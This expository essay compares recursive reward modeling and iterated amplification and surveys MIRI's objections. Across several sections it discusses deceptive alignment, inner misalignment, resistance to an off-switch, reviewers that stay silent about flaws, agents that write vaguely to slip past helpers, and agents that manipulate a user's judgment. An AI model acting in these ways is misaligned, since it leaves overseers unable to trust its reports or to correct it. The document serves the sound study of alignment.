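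1. The expert answers a sample of questions with $X$'s help, and the training program records every decision the expert makes.
2. A second model, $H'$, learns from these records to predict which subquestions the expert will ask and how the expert will combine the replies.
3. $H'$ takes the expert's place and answers many more questions with $X$'s help.
4. $X$ learns to give those answers directly, without any subquestions.

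The second model is there to save the expert's time. At the start, $X$'s answers are random and useless, so the expert can only answer questions that are easy enough to do alone. $X$ learns to copy these answers. With its help, the expert can then answer slightly harder questions, and $X$ learns to copy those answers too.

The experiments used a hand-written program in place of a human expert. They covered five puzzles, each small enough for the researchers to know the right answers.

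| Puzzle | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where will an item be after up to 63 rounds of moves? | Ask about half the rounds, then about the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by two others? | Ask for the values of those two | 6,000 |
| Union find | What label does the group containing this point have? | Find a point nearer to the label and ask about that one | 20,000 |
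| Wildcard search | What do the values add up to for all binary strings that match 0\*\*1\*\*? | Put 0 for the first star, then 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from one point to another? | Find the first step, then ask how far is left | 24,000 |

In permutation powering, the agent gets a table of where each of 64 items moves in one round, and might have to work out where an item will be after 40 rounds. The program queries $X$ for the item's position after 20 rounds, then for where an item starting there will be after another 20. For two or three rounds, the program doesn't need $X$, because it can look up single moves in the table. $X$ therefore learns to handle two and three rounds first, then four to seven, and eventually 32 to 63. Following the splits all the way down would take 40 look-ups, whereas the trained $X$ answers in one go.

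Some splits are less tidy. In the shortest-path puzzle, the program finds a first step by getting a suggestion from $X$ and then an alternative, which is either a second suggestion from $X$ or a random neighbouring point. If both are neighbours, the program queries $X$ for each one's distance to the destination and keeps the closer one. An untrained $X$ often suggests points that aren't neighbours. If neither candidate is a neighbour, the program returns a random neighbour, so the answers start out random and gradually improve.

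$X$ learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a network trained on the correct answers. It needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, because it had to generate its own answers. Amplification needed the 6,000 to 24,000 calls in the table, while the other network needed tens of millions of correct answers.

These two figures count different things, because $X$ also trained on a very large number of questions that $H'$ and $X$ itself answered. The saving is in the expert's labour, which matters most when the expert is a person. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more examples, but think the general pattern will hold because splitting a question is easier than answering it without help.

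Mistakes can build up here, as they can in recursive reward modeling, because each harder question depends on several right answers to easier ones. Suppose $X$ answered 99% of two-round questions correctly and made no new mistakes on questions about more rounds. Each doubling of the number of rounds would square its accuracy, which would fall to about 85% at 32 rounds. In the experiment, the amplified system soon got almost every two- and three-round question right, so it had reliable answers to use for harder questions. Research has no equally reliable starting point, since even a simple question about what an earlier paper found can be disputed.

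The experiments show that the training process can be stable and efficient when there is a good way to split the question. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy way people would do it. The researchers also knew in advance which subquestions would come up, so they could include them all in the training questions. For a real subject, someone would have to work out which subquestions might come up.

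Christiano and colleagues still thought real tasks were within reach, because a person and several copies of $X$ only have to do slightly better than one copy. If ten copies together do 10% better than a single copy, $X$ has something to learn from. The copies can work one after another, so it doesn't matter if a task is hard to do in parallel. Unlike the staff of an organisation, they have no careers or rivalries to manage. That last advantage assumes the copies are already aligned, which the method is supposed to achieve.

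### One research paper, written both ways

Leike and colleagues give the version of amplification that splits up the task a name of its own, *imitating expert reasoning*. They explain it with the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert might ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each of them eats in a year, and how long pineapples stay in storage. With 6 million people, a guess of two pineapples each per year and two weeks in storage, the answer is

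$$6{,}000{,}000 \times 2 \times \tfrac{2}{52} \approx 460{,}000$$

A model that learns to split questions as the expert does can answer faster, or developers can run many copies of it at once. They could also search the expert's reasoning for inconsistencies and resolve them, or train a new model to answer directly.

Leike and colleagues describe the task of producing a research paper only under recursive reward modeling, but one can also work through it under iterated amplification. In an invented example, the research question is whether an image classifier learns faster when it sees easy pictures before hard ones.

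Under imitation of expert reasoning, an experienced researcher splits the question into smaller ones: what others have found, which experiment would settle the matter, what the results show, and how the paper should present them. Copies of $X$ take one question each and may split it again. Choosing the experiment, for instance, raises the questions of how to measure a picture's difficulty and what else might differ between the two groups of classifiers. Running the experiment is like looking up a single move in the permutation table, because the answer comes from outside rather than from reasoning.

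The researcher then combines the answers into a paper. $H'$ learns from the records how the researcher splits questions and combines answers. $X$ learns to write, in a single step, the paper that answering the whole tree of questions would have produced. In the early rounds, $X$ might only be able to define a term or summarise an abstract, so the researcher would do almost all the work.

Under recursive reward modeling, the agent learns to do research from reward rather than from demonstrations, and the user trains helpers to review its papers. One helper checks the experiments and might notice that the classifiers that saw easy pictures first also trained for longer. Another looks for earlier papers with the same finding, and a third marks passages that are unclear or don't match the data. To train the first helper, the user could plant mistakes in sound papers and reward it for finding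 them. The user then compares papers using the helpers' reports, as with the drafts of the fantasy novel.

| | Imitating expert reasoning | Recursive reward modeling |
|---|---|---|
| What people split up | The research question | The review of the finished paper |
| What the person supplies | Subquestions, and ways of combining the answers | Judgments of the papers and of the helpers' reports |
| What the agent learns from | Papers that the expert and copies of the agent produce together | Rewards that a model predicts from the person's judgments |
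| What training asks of the agent | To match the paper that the team would write | To write whatever paper earns the most reward |

### Reach, trust and cost

An agent that imitates a person can hardly do better than that person, except by working faster and more consistently. Amplification overcomes this limit because $X$ imitates an expert who has help, and the help improves with every round. If all goes well, Christiano and colleagues write, $X$ ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of the expert. Such a team could read everything published on image classifiers, but it would still reason as the expert does when splitting up questions. Leike and colleagues point out that a crucial insight may come from an analogy with a very different problem, and that such insights may be hard for an agent to learn from records of what people did.

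An agent trained by reinforcement learning could discover an experiment nobody on the team would have thought of, much as AlphaGo found move 37. The user only has to recognise that the experiment is good. Recursive reward modeling can therefore go further beyond human ability wherever good work is easier to recognise than to do. It is limited by what the user and the helpers can recognise together. If they mistook a very original paper for a confused one, training would push the agent back towards ordinary papers.

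Leike and colleagues think trust is an advantage of imitating expert reasoning, which aims to produce agents that people can interpret more easily and trust more than agents trained by recursive reward modeling. In the research example, a reader could follow the tree of questions down from the conclusion and check any branch. Users of recursive reward modeling can give feedback on how an agent reached its result, but they don't have to, and doing so may be difficult if the policy is hard to interpret.

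The advantage is smaller than it looks, because the tree is only part of the training process. Christiano and colleagues discard it at the end and say that $X$ will generally not follow the same steps. $X$ may learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole, which they count as a strength because solving the pieces separately can be much less efficient. But anyone who wanted to see the reasoning behind a paper by $X$ would have to run the amplified system on the same question and compare the results. That check would be useful, but it would only show how a team could have arrived at the paper, and $X$ might have done so differently.

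Leike and colleagues also think that imitating expert reasoning might not be economically competitive. They say this depends on how good the expert's reasoning is and whether evaluating the task is easier than doing it. This is a serious drawback by their own standards, because they wanted aligned agents to cost no more than others. If the more trustworthy method costs too much, developers will probably use a cheaper, less trustworthy one.

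Much of the difficulty of imitation comes from needing people who are good at the task. Someone who has never designed an experiment can't show a model how to split up the design of one, but people who aren't experts can often give the feedback that reward modeling needs. Recursive reward modeling also takes a lot of work. The agent may have to write many bad papers, each with experiments to run, before it writes a good one, and every helper needs training too.

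In 2017, Christiano had set a target for such costs in a scheme where an amplified overseer supplies the reward. If the overseer costs 1,000 times as much to run as the agent, but training uses it only once for every 10,000 runs of the agent, it adds 10% to the cost of training. Christiano said he would be happy with a total of 20%, with the other 10% going to learning the reward and making the agent robust.

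The two methods are also likely to go wrong in different ways. Splitting up a question can hide a problem that someone would notice only by looking at all the parts together. One copy of $X$ might correctly report that the classifiers learned faster from sorted pictures, and another might correctly report that those classifiers saw each picture twice. If nobody compares the two answers, the paper will attribute the faster learning to the sorting when it came from the extra practice.

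In recursive reward modeling, a helper reads the whole paper and has a better chance of noticing. But the agent earns reward for whatever gets past the helpers, so it might learn to describe its training schedule so vaguely that they can't tell how often each classifier saw the pictures. An agent that learns by imitation has less incentive to do this, because a vague passage that its teacher wouldn't have written counts as a mistake.

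That protection depends on how developers distil the amplified system into $X$. Christiano and colleagues used supervised learning, in which $X$ learns to predict the amplified system's answers. In many important applications, though, they suspected they would learn a reward function from the amplified system and train $X$ to maximise it. $X$ would then have the same incentive to write whatever the amplified system would approve, even if it is flawed, and the method would be much more like DeepMind's.

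### Whether DeepMind had proposed something new

In the comments on Vika's post, Wei Dai asked whether the new agenda was a subset of Christiano's. He linked to a post in which Christiano had already discussed something very similar, including the recursive use of reward modeling, as one possible version of his approach. If the new agenda was a subset, Dai was pleased that Christiano's agenda would get more resources, but disappointed that DeepMind probably wouldn't soon offer an independent approach based on machine learning, let alone a more promising one. When another reader pointed out that DeepMind's blog post links to iterated amplification, Dai replied that he knew the paper cited it too, and that he was trying to find out whether the team was proposing anything new.

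In March 2017, Christiano proposed a scheme that fits Dai's description. A person would have an hour to think and could consult an agent thousands of times during that hour. The person's judgments would then define a reward function, and reinforcement learning would train the next agent on it. DeepMind's procedure has the same outline, but it gives each helper the specific job of evaluating the next agent's work. This evaluation has to be simpler and narrower than the work itself. In Christiano's scheme, the person could consult the agent about anything.

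Leike replied that he was "not entirely sure", and that other people also seemed to struggle to understand Christiano's agenda. While developing recursive reward modeling, the team had thought amplification was a quite different method, which they later named imitating expert reasoning. Leike had since come to see amplification as a broad framework for training systems with a human in the loop. He listed recursive reward modeling, imitating expert reasoning, debate and AlphaGo as instances of it, and said it wasn't obvious to him what *wouldn't* be one. He then passed Dai's question on to Christiano.

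Christiano answered that recursive reward modeling fits his framework, though as he understood it, DeepMind had arrived at it "mostly independently". He expected work on each to be useful for the other. He also disagreed with some of Leike's description. For example, he said the human isn't essential, because the process might start from a simple core of reasoning that accepts correction. Christiano thought developers would probably arrive at this kind of training procedure even without reading his work, because it comes naturally with current machine learning. He had meant the framework as a tool for analysis, not a way to claim these ideas as his own, and he hoped he hadn't made it harder for others to get credit for ideas that fit it.

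Leike had a point, since a framework broad enough to include AlphaGo can't show that any particular method is safe, but it does identify which questions to ask about a method. AlphaGo's developers didn't need to ask whether search preserves alignment, because the rules of the game defined winning. Anyone who trains an agent to do research has to ask whether the user's goals stay the same when the user has help, and whether the new agent has learned to pursue those goals.

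Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed earlier in 2018, shares features with both methods. Two copies of an agent take turns making short statements about a question, and a person reads the transcript and picks the copy that contributed the most true and useful statements. Like the helpers in recursive reward modeling, each debater helps the person judge by exposing weaknesses in what the other proposes. Like amplification, debate breaks a hard question into smaller ones. Christiano and colleagues point out that in amplification an independent copy of the agent answers each subquestion, whereas in debate the answer comes from a player trained to defend one side. In a first experiment with images of handwritten digits, debaters improved the accuracy of a classifier that could see only a few pixels. Leike and colleagues call the result promising, but ask whether telling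 the truth is still easier than lying when statements are hard to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are more persuasive than they are. Christiano didn't think debate fits his framework on its face, but he and Irving believed that debate and amplification would probably either both work or both fail. A later forum post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, describes debate and recursive reward modeling as plausible approaches for "mildly superhuman systems". Both build directly on reward modeling from people's preferences, which later became widely known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

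### An instance of the framework and a rival to one version

Recursive reward modeling is an instance of iterated amplification in its overall form. The user and the helpers together are the amplified system, and distillation is the training of the reward model and the next agent. Leike and colleagues describe their method as iterated amplification with reward modeling in place of supervised or imitation learning. Recursive reward modeling therefore needs Christiano's three conditions to hold as much as any other version does.

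Recursive reward modeling is an alternative to imitating expert reasoning, the version of amplification most people had in mind in 2018. A developer with a limited budget has to choose between paying experts to show how they reason and paying people to judge finished work. The case for judging finished work is stronger when the work is easier to check. If a research paper takes as long to check as to write, the main argument for recursive reward modeling disappears, and it makes more sense to pay for reasoning that people can follow. Developers can also combine the two methods. For instance, a helper that reviews experiments could learn by imitating how an expert reviewer splits up a review. OpenAI later split up whole books and used human feedback to train models to summarise them.

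Dai's disappointment was therefore partly justified. Finding that trained agents often pursue different goals from their teachers' would count against both methods. Proof that experts can't usefully split up research questions would count much more against imitating expert reasoning than against recursive reward modeling. Recursive reward modeling would still need people to split up the review of a paper, but journals and conferences have long done that.

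## MIRI's objections and DeepMind's answers

MIRI's researchers appear never to have written a formal reply to recursive reward modeling. MIRI's *December 2018 Newsletter* (2018) linked to the DeepMind paper without comment in a list of news from elsewhere. Most of the MIRI researchers' arguments that bear on the proposal were about something else, usually Christiano's amplification or trained systems in general. Evan Hubinger wrote the most direct assessment in 2020, while he was working at MIRI.

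The two groups knew each other's work well. Leike began as a theorist studying an idealised agent called AIXI, and in 2016 he published a paper with two MIRI researchers. According to Shah's Alignment Newsletter, he turned to experiments after systems such as AlphaZero made deep reinforcement learning look like a plausible path to general AI. He then looked for safety techniques that fitted the way people were building AI.

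### Clearer concepts or working experiments

Two days after Krakovna announced the DeepMind paper, Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* why MIRI was doing something different. He called MIRI's aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without continually talking nonsense by accident. For example, at ten he wondered what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, and the best mathematicians of 1700 would have been just as confused. By twenty he had learned the concepts he needed, which later mathematicians had worked out.

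Soares thinks "optimisation" and "aiming" are still confused ideas of this kind. AlphaGo doesn't seem likely to take over the world, partly because it reasons about a Go board and not about the world. But he couldn't say exactly what reasoning about the world involves. Ancient hunter-gatherers did it well even though they believed that spirits filled the forest. If some alignment problems appear only in systems that reason about the world, experiments on Atari games might not reveal them, and nobody could predict when they would start.

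MIRI studies embedded agency to clear up one such confusion. AIXI, the agent Leike had studied, considers every environment that a computer could simulate and takes the action with the best expected reward. It acts on the world from outside, and it can't include itself in the environments it considers because it needs more computation than any computer could provide. A real agent has to fit its model of the world inside its own memory, and Demski and Garrabrant stress that it also has to reason about itself as a physical object. For example, an office robot can't store a perfect model of an office that contains the robot and its model, and it can damage its own circuits by spilling water on them. Its parts can also pursue conflicting goals, which is the difficulty that matters most for reward modeling.

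Leike and colleagues use the older picture, in which the agent is separate from its environment. That picture fails for reward tampering, because the reward model is part of the world and an agent might gain access to it.

Their paper briefly discusses MIRI's agenda. They say its formal tools might be necessary for verifying agents that design improved versions of themselves. But they add that some of the agenda's questions have turned out to be very difficult, and that even complete answers would leave a gap between the theory and real systems. For now, they write, people should treat such answers as "intuition pumps for practical alignment questions". This is less dismissive than it sounds, because they cite Garrabrant for it and Soares says something similar. Soares says that logical induction, MIRI's theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims, was never meant for building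 systems, and nobody uses it that way.

Soares and Leike's team disagreed mostly about what to do first. Soares thought a general AI built on principles similar to those of current systems would be too opaque to align, even after major progress on making current systems robust. Leike and colleagues described their agenda as "shovel-ready" because researchers could keep testing it in games with the score hidden, as in the Atari experiments.

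The Atari experiments give some support to DeepMind's side. The frozen reward models failed in a specific and repeatable way that researchers could see without a better definition of optimisation. But the experiments don't address Soares's worry about failures that simple systems can't have. MIRI's alternative is harder to judge because MIRI had decided to keep most new results private. Soares acknowledged that this would make it harder to get feedback from researchers elsewhere.

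### Yudkowsky's case against amplification

Six months before DeepMind published its proposal, Yudkowsky had criticised a close relative of it, Christiano's capability amplification, in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). His overall complaint was that he couldn't find a version of the scheme in which every part worked at once. Christiano's answer to one difficulty seemed to make another worse. Four of Yudkowsky's more specific doubts are worth testing against recursive reward modeling, which trains agents on outcomes instead of having them imitate people.

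One concern is that even if a system imitates a person's answers very accurately, developers don't know that this is *all* it does. Whatever produces the answers might also do something else when conditions change. This concern applies at least as strongly to recursive reward modeling, since a system rewarded for outcomes can use any reasoning that leads to a good score.

Yudkowsky also doubted that a system made of aligned parts would itself be aligned. He drew on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man produces sensible replies in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters, without understanding any of them. Similarly, thousands of well-meaning assistants who each answer a small subquestion might together carry out a line of reasoning that none of them understands, so their good intentions would be little evidence of where it leads. DeepMind's method avoids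 part of this problem because one agent writes the whole research paper or novel. But the problem remains in the evaluation, where each helper examines one aspect and nobody may understand the whole.

Of Yudkowsky's objections to amplification, his doubt about ability applies least well to recursive reward modeling. Amplification requires people who each work on a problem for a short time to achieve what an expert does after years of study, by passing questions and answers to each other. Yudkowsky didn't see why they could. An agent trained by reinforcement learning doesn't have to find its ideas this way. But if recognising a good idea also takes years of study, the user and the helpers face the same difficulty.

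The last doubt is about *corrigibility*, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Christiano hoped that a roughly corrigible system would help people make it more so, and that errors would therefore shrink over time. Yudkowsky thought corrigibility was too unnatural for that. A system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from changing the goal, so a small error could grow instead. Leike and colleagues treat resistance to an off-switch as one of the specification problems that a good reward model should teach the agent to avoid, rather than relying on Christiano's argument. The objection still applies in another form, since an agent could learn that people penalise resistance but still not accept correction.

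Christiano took the point about unwanted extra behaviour seriously. He had already written about using adversarial training, interpretability and verification to improve how systems behave in the worst case. DeepMind's paper also discusses all three. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether these tools would be enough.

### A correct reward and a wrong goal

Yudkowsky's point that training doesn't settle what else a system does became the basis of a more precise argument. In its 2018 fundraising post, MIRI listed a forthcoming paper, "The Inner Alignment Problem", by Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Garrabrant. The paper came out in 2019 as *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and MIRI called it one of its new core resources on alignment.

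Hubinger and his co-authors describe training as a search, in which an algorithm adjusts a network until it scores well on some objective. A network that scores well might itself search for ways to achieve a goal. They call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*, and nothing guarantees that its goal matches the training objective. The usual example is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans developed other goals that usually helped them do this, such as eating sweet food and having sex, but artificial sweeteners and contraception now let them pursue those goals without getting calories or having children.

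The paper divides alignment into *outer alignment*, the match between what the developers want and the objective they train on, and *inner alignment*, the match between that objective and the goal the trained system pursues.

An experiment by Lauro Langosco, David Krueger (who co-wrote DeepMind's paper) and colleagues shows how a mismatch can arise. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent was still good at avoiding obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

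Suppose that a developer had used reward modeling here, and that the reward model was perfect. It would give a reward for reaching the coin and nothing for reaching the end. Let $D$ be the set of situations that come up in training, let $\pi_{\text{coin}}$ be the best policy for reaching the coin, and let $\pi_{\text{end}}$ be the best policy for reaching the end. Then

$$\pi_{\text{coin}}(h) = \pi_{\text{end}}(h) \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in } D$$

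The two policies behave the same way in training and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't determine which one the agent learns. That depends on which is easier for the network to find. A more accurate reward model wouldn't help, because the reward model is already correct. More varied training would help, but only if someone thought to vary the coin's position.

Hubinger and his co-authors also describe a worse case, *deceptive alignment*. A system might have a goal that extends beyond the current round of training, understand that training will change it if it behaves badly, and expect this threat to end eventually. Such a system would have a reason to behave well until then. More varied training may not help, since the system would behave well in any situation it recognised as training.

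Ordinary testing is a weak defence even if the agent isn't deceptive. If an agent misbehaves in one situation out of 10,000, a thousand random tests will miss the problem about 90% of the time ($0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.905$). If the agent can tell a test from real use, more tests hardly help, because it could behave well only during tests.

Recursion could make this problem harder to contain. A helper with the wrong goal might review programs accurately for years and fail to mention a flaw only when the flaw served that goal. If the agents were copies of one agent, an agent and its reviewer could have the same wrong goal.

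Two of DeepMind's terms include inner misalignment, in which an agent remains competent but pursues a different goal, but both are broader. The reward-result gap is the difference between the reward model and the reward an agent seems to pursue. It would include the CoinRun agent, but the causes that Leike and colleagues list are mostly failures to learn. For example, they point out that even agents that are provably ideal in a certain sense may never find the best policy because they explore too little. The gap between the design and revealed specifications is broader still, since it includes any behaviour that departs from what the designers wrote down.

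Leike and colleagues came close to the problem elsewhere in the paper. Among the specification problems, they list the danger that an agent might create unaligned subagents to help it achieve its goals, and they cite a page on "optimization daemons" from Arbital, a website that Yudkowsky helped to found. That page is about optimisers that arise *inside* a system through a hard search for good performance, without any agent deciding to create them. The difference matters because Leike and colleagues hope to remove specification problems with the right reward function. A good reward could discourage an agent from building a dangerous helper, but it can't discourage a wrong goal that earns full reward throughout training.

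In late 2018, before he joined DeepMind, Shah thought such inner optimisers were quite likely, though not certain, to appear, and that they could be catastrophic if left unchecked.

### Hubinger's four criteria

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger applied the distinction between inner and outer alignment to recursive reward modeling. He also asked whether each proposal was competitive, meaning that developers could afford to train a system that way and that the system would perform well enough for people to choose it. These are roughly the economic requirements DeepMind had set for itself.

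Hubinger assessed the method in combination with *relaxed adversarial training*, in which an overseer looks for kinds of situation where a model would behave unacceptably, and training then penalises the model for them. The training is "relaxed" because the overseer can work from a description of a situation instead of constructing it in full. This helps when the model would recognise a constructed situation as fake, but it requires the overseer to understand the model well enough to predict what it would do.

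A training objective is **outer aligned** if an agent that did perfectly on it would be aligned. With pure imitation, repeated amplification approaches a huge tree of people who consult other people. In recursive reward modeling, the people instead consult agents that maximise reward, so it is less clear that the whole tree would give good judgments.

Reward modeling does nothing by itself to make an agent adopt the goal it is trained on, so inner alignment depends on relaxed adversarial training. The overseer is a person helped by the current model, and that person would have to keep up with each new model as it improves.

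Recursive reward modeling's training competitiveness is highest if developers would use reinforcement learning to build capable systems anyway. The main extra work is then collecting human feedback and searching for bad behaviour.

**Performance competitiveness.** The agent isn't limited to imitating people, so its performance depends on how well the assisted user can judge its work.

The case for training competitiveness has strengthened since 2020, because developers adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback for commercial language models without needing a safety argument to persuade them. Inner alignment, the criterion for which the proposal relies most on an outside technique, has had no comparable success.

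### Systems that learn what people approve of

Some of the concerns had support at both MIRI and DeepMind. In early 2019, MIRI published *Thoughts on Human Models*, a joint post by Garrabrant and Ramana Kumar, who was a research scientist at DeepMind and a research associate at MIRI. Kumar had also given Leike and colleagues detailed feedback on their paper. The post discusses whether developers should be wary of AI systems that model people at all, including systems that learn human preferences.

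Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a system that designs public transport for a new city. Its designs look reasonable, and it gives good arguments for them. If the system has never modelled people, their approval is decent evidence that the designs are good. Approval is weaker evidence if the system was trained on it, because the system may have learned what convinces people as well as what makes a good transport system. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more work on approaches that avoid human models, though they didn't conclude that everyone should stop using them. MIRI later highlighted a debate between Garrabrant and Shah on whether the first general AI systems should avoid modelling people.

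The argument raises a difficulty for recursive reward modeling, where each agent learns to please a user and then helps that user evaluate the next agent. The user could reduce the problem by checking the helpers' claims against facts, such as whether a reported bug crashes the program, though this is harder for a transport plan.

Abram Demski of MIRI addressed a different weakness of human feedback in *Learning Normativity* (2020). People give imperfect feedback, and they also have imperfect ideas about how a system should interpret it. Demski wanted a system that could accept corrections at every level, including corrections to how it treats corrections, and that treated no level as final. Such a system might have learned what the Atari annotators meant when they rewarded promising exploration.

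Leike and colleagues also saw this problem and called it a bootstrapping problem, because an algorithm that doesn't yet know how to interpret feedback has to learn how from feedback. They suggested starting with simple forms such as comparisons and demonstrations, then using those to teach richer ones, and hoped that recursive reward modeling might help. Demski's agenda is therefore related to theirs and doesn't refute it. Their recursion goes from easier tasks to harder ones, while his goes from feedback to feedback about feedback, and a system could need both.

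### Shah and Yudkowsky in 2021

In November 2021, Shah, who had joined DeepMind by then, and Yudkowsky argued in writing for several days about how hard alignment is. Soares and others joined in. Much of the conversation was about using AI systems to help people oversee other AI systems, although they hadn't set out to discuss recursive reward modeling.

Yudkowsky believed that people stay optimistic by keeping their plans vague. They imagine an AI assistant designing molecular machines when they ask how useful it could be, but giving a mathematician a hint when they ask how safe it would be. He wanted to know what an assistant would do if it were both safe and powerful enough to matter.

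Shah answered that an assistant could, for example, inspect another network and give its parts names that people understand, or rewrite the network as readable code. It could also search for inputs on which the other system would do something people consider bad, and developers could train the system against that behavior. Leike and colleagues had proposed similar jobs for helpers. Yudkowsky replied that he had thought of many such ideas and expected them to fall short. He argued that better transparency might give developers stronger evidence that a system was planning to kill them, but no way to make it stop. Shah pointed out that training on the bad cases is an attempt to change the system. Yudkowsky expected that kind of fix to remove the warning signs without removing their cause.

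Shah then imagined an example much like reward modeling, in which a model learns to reply to messages while people compare its replies, as in the Atari experiments. It would practise only on tasks where it was too weak to do harm or fool its judges, and developers would hope that its good behaviour carried over to more powerful work. Yudkowsky expected its competence to carry over but its corrigibility to fail. Shah saw no particular reason to expect either safety or disaster.

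Soares explained the asymmetry by arguing that almost every task rewards the same general patterns of effective thinking, so training teaches them repeatedly. He said the values people want a system to pursue aren't built into the tasks in this way and have no simple boundary. Shah replied that internet text contains a great deal about human values, and that training on human feedback isn't far removed from those values.

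Shah's reply seems right about what a system can know, but it doesn't settle what the system will pursue, and he didn't claim that it did. When Soares asked him to describe the problem as MIRI saw it, Shah said that even if developers could train directly on the right target, the system might end up pursuing something else that had only coincided with that target in training. Soares accepted this as a fair summary. So both sides agreed that inner misalignment could happen, though Yudkowsky thought it almost certainly would.

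Yudkowsky also argued that some work can't be learned from feedback. Developers can't have a system build a billion molecular machines and mark the lethal ones as bad, because the first lethal one would kill the people giving the feedback. They may also have no good examples to reward, or be unable to tell good from bad. DeepMind's paper partly answers this by letting the user judge hypothetical outcomes, or approve a written plan before anyone carries it out. But Yudkowsky thought a plan could be just as dangerous when people carried it out themselves, since no human could check what megabytes of instructions for assembling atoms would do.

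Recursive reward modeling might get round that objection by training helpers to do the checking. This works only if checking the instructions is easier than writing them, and if the helpers report honestly on what they find. Leike has been particularly hopeful about evaluation in alignment research, but Yudkowsky was sceptical of using AI even there, because he thought any system good enough to make a real difference would already be dangerous.

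The participants also compared reward modeling with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which an agent is unsure what the user wants and tries to find out. Shah said that a reward-modeling agent doesn't, by default, choose useful questions to ask, act cautiously while it is unsure, or prefer actions that would be good on any reasonable guess about the user's wishes. An agent in the cooperative framework would do all three because of its objective. People could teach a reward-modeling agent these habits by rewarding them, but it would learn each one separately. Soares objected that the cooperative agent isn't corrigible either, because it stops accepting correction once it thinks it knows best, even if its designers set it up wrongly.

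### DeepMind's survey and goal misgeneralisation

In June 2022, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which makes 43 claims about why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. Several apply directly to reward modeling. He argued that human raters make systematic errors, so a system that learns their judgments perfectly also learns the errors, and maximising what it learned would be fatal. He also argued that training a system on an exact objective doesn't make the system itself pursue that objective, and that people can't work out the consequences of a much smarter system's output by inspecting it.

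DeepMind's alignment team discussed Yudkowsky's list, and that August Krakovna published eight members' anonymous opinions in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Each member had rated every claim on a scale from agreement to disagreement. The claims they agreed with most included inner misalignment, the lack of any reliable measure of whether an output is aligned, and the idea that corrigibility is unnatural. They disagreed strongly with his claim that the world needs a "pivotal act", a single drastic step by a few people to prevent anyone from building dangerous AI.

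Some of DeepMind's own researchers accepted much of MIRI's diagnosis, but the ratings make their agreement look greater than it was. Krakovna noted that people often agreed with a claim as stated but not with how much danger it implied, and that the survey should have asked about the two separately. The eight respondents were also only part of one team. They listed several consequences for their work, including more interpretability research and more *process-based feedback*, meaning feedback on how a system reaches its results. In 2018, such feedback had been optional in recursive reward modeling.

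The team's paper on goal misgeneralisation, which Shah and colleagues published that autumn, was the more substantial response. The shield-gathering agent is one of its examples. In another, an agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It trained alongside an expert that did so, and learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the new partner too, even though it received negative rewards.

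The researchers also found a case in a language model called Gopher. They showed it examples of arithmetic problems with two unknown values, which it had to ask for before answering. When given a problem with no unknowns, such as adding 6 and 2, the model still asked a question, for instance what 6 was.

These examples addressed the part of MIRI's concern that researchers could test. Hubinger and his co-authors had written about networks that carry out a search internally, and it is difficult to establish that any real network does this. Shah and colleagues needed only to show that a system stayed competent but pursued the wrong goal, even though its training feedback was correct. This is easier to demonstrate, but the demonstrations are mild, and none of the systems hid its goal. Shah's team discussed deception through a hypothetical example in which one assistant does what people want and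 another behaves identically until it can safely stop.

More varied training fixed the shield-gathering agent, which supports Shah's view that the problem is sometimes manageable. This result doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's view, because the researchers knew what the wrong goal was and could see the agent pursuing it. Recursive reward modeling is for tasks where the user might not notice that an agent is pursuing the wrong goal.

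### MIRI's position since 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares eventually came to regard their earlier alignment research as a failure. Leike and colleagues had therefore been right to doubt that the theoretical work would soon lead to a way of aligning real systems. MIRI's leaders concluded that nobody else had found a way to do this either. They had no new research direction promising enough to reorganise the institute around, and it turned mainly to policy and public communication.

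In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building a superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. The argument from evolution that Soares used in 2018 is still central to their case. They say that developers train AI systems without designing what goes on inside, and the systems end up with goals that nobody chose. They also reject having AI systems solve alignment, for much the same reason Yudkowsky had given Shah. They argue that weak systems can't do it and that people couldn't trust a system strong enough to try. In 2018, Soares had hoped to find better foundations before anyone built such a system, but the book calls for an international agreement to stop anyone from building one.

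## Other responses and the later use of the taxonomy

MIRI's researchers worried mostly about what goes on inside a trained agent. Wei Dai worried about the person who trains it.

### A user who can't be relied on either

In the comments on Vika's announcement, Dai objected that an agent may change the user's surroundings until the user's judgment is no longer reliable. The agent can do this without lying to anyone or altering the reward model. Dai thought one could perhaps call this a form of reward hacking, though Leike and colleagues don't mention it when they discuss reward hacking.

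They do describe nearly the same fault in the reward model, which is unreliable in situations unlike its training data. Their main remedy is to get fresh feedback from the user, which doesn't help if the user has the same fault.

Dai later wrote about why human values might fail in this way, as the Alignment Newsletter reported. Many people wouldn't know how to judge an astronomical number of tiny harms, such as specks of dust in the eye. People also form their values within a particular picture of the world, and if that picture changes, it isn't clear how to carry the values over to the new one.

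Leike considered the problem outside the paper's scope. But he agreed that developers have to be confident that the human is aligned, or at least that the human notices when their own judgment is unreliable and then uses a fallback or asks for help.

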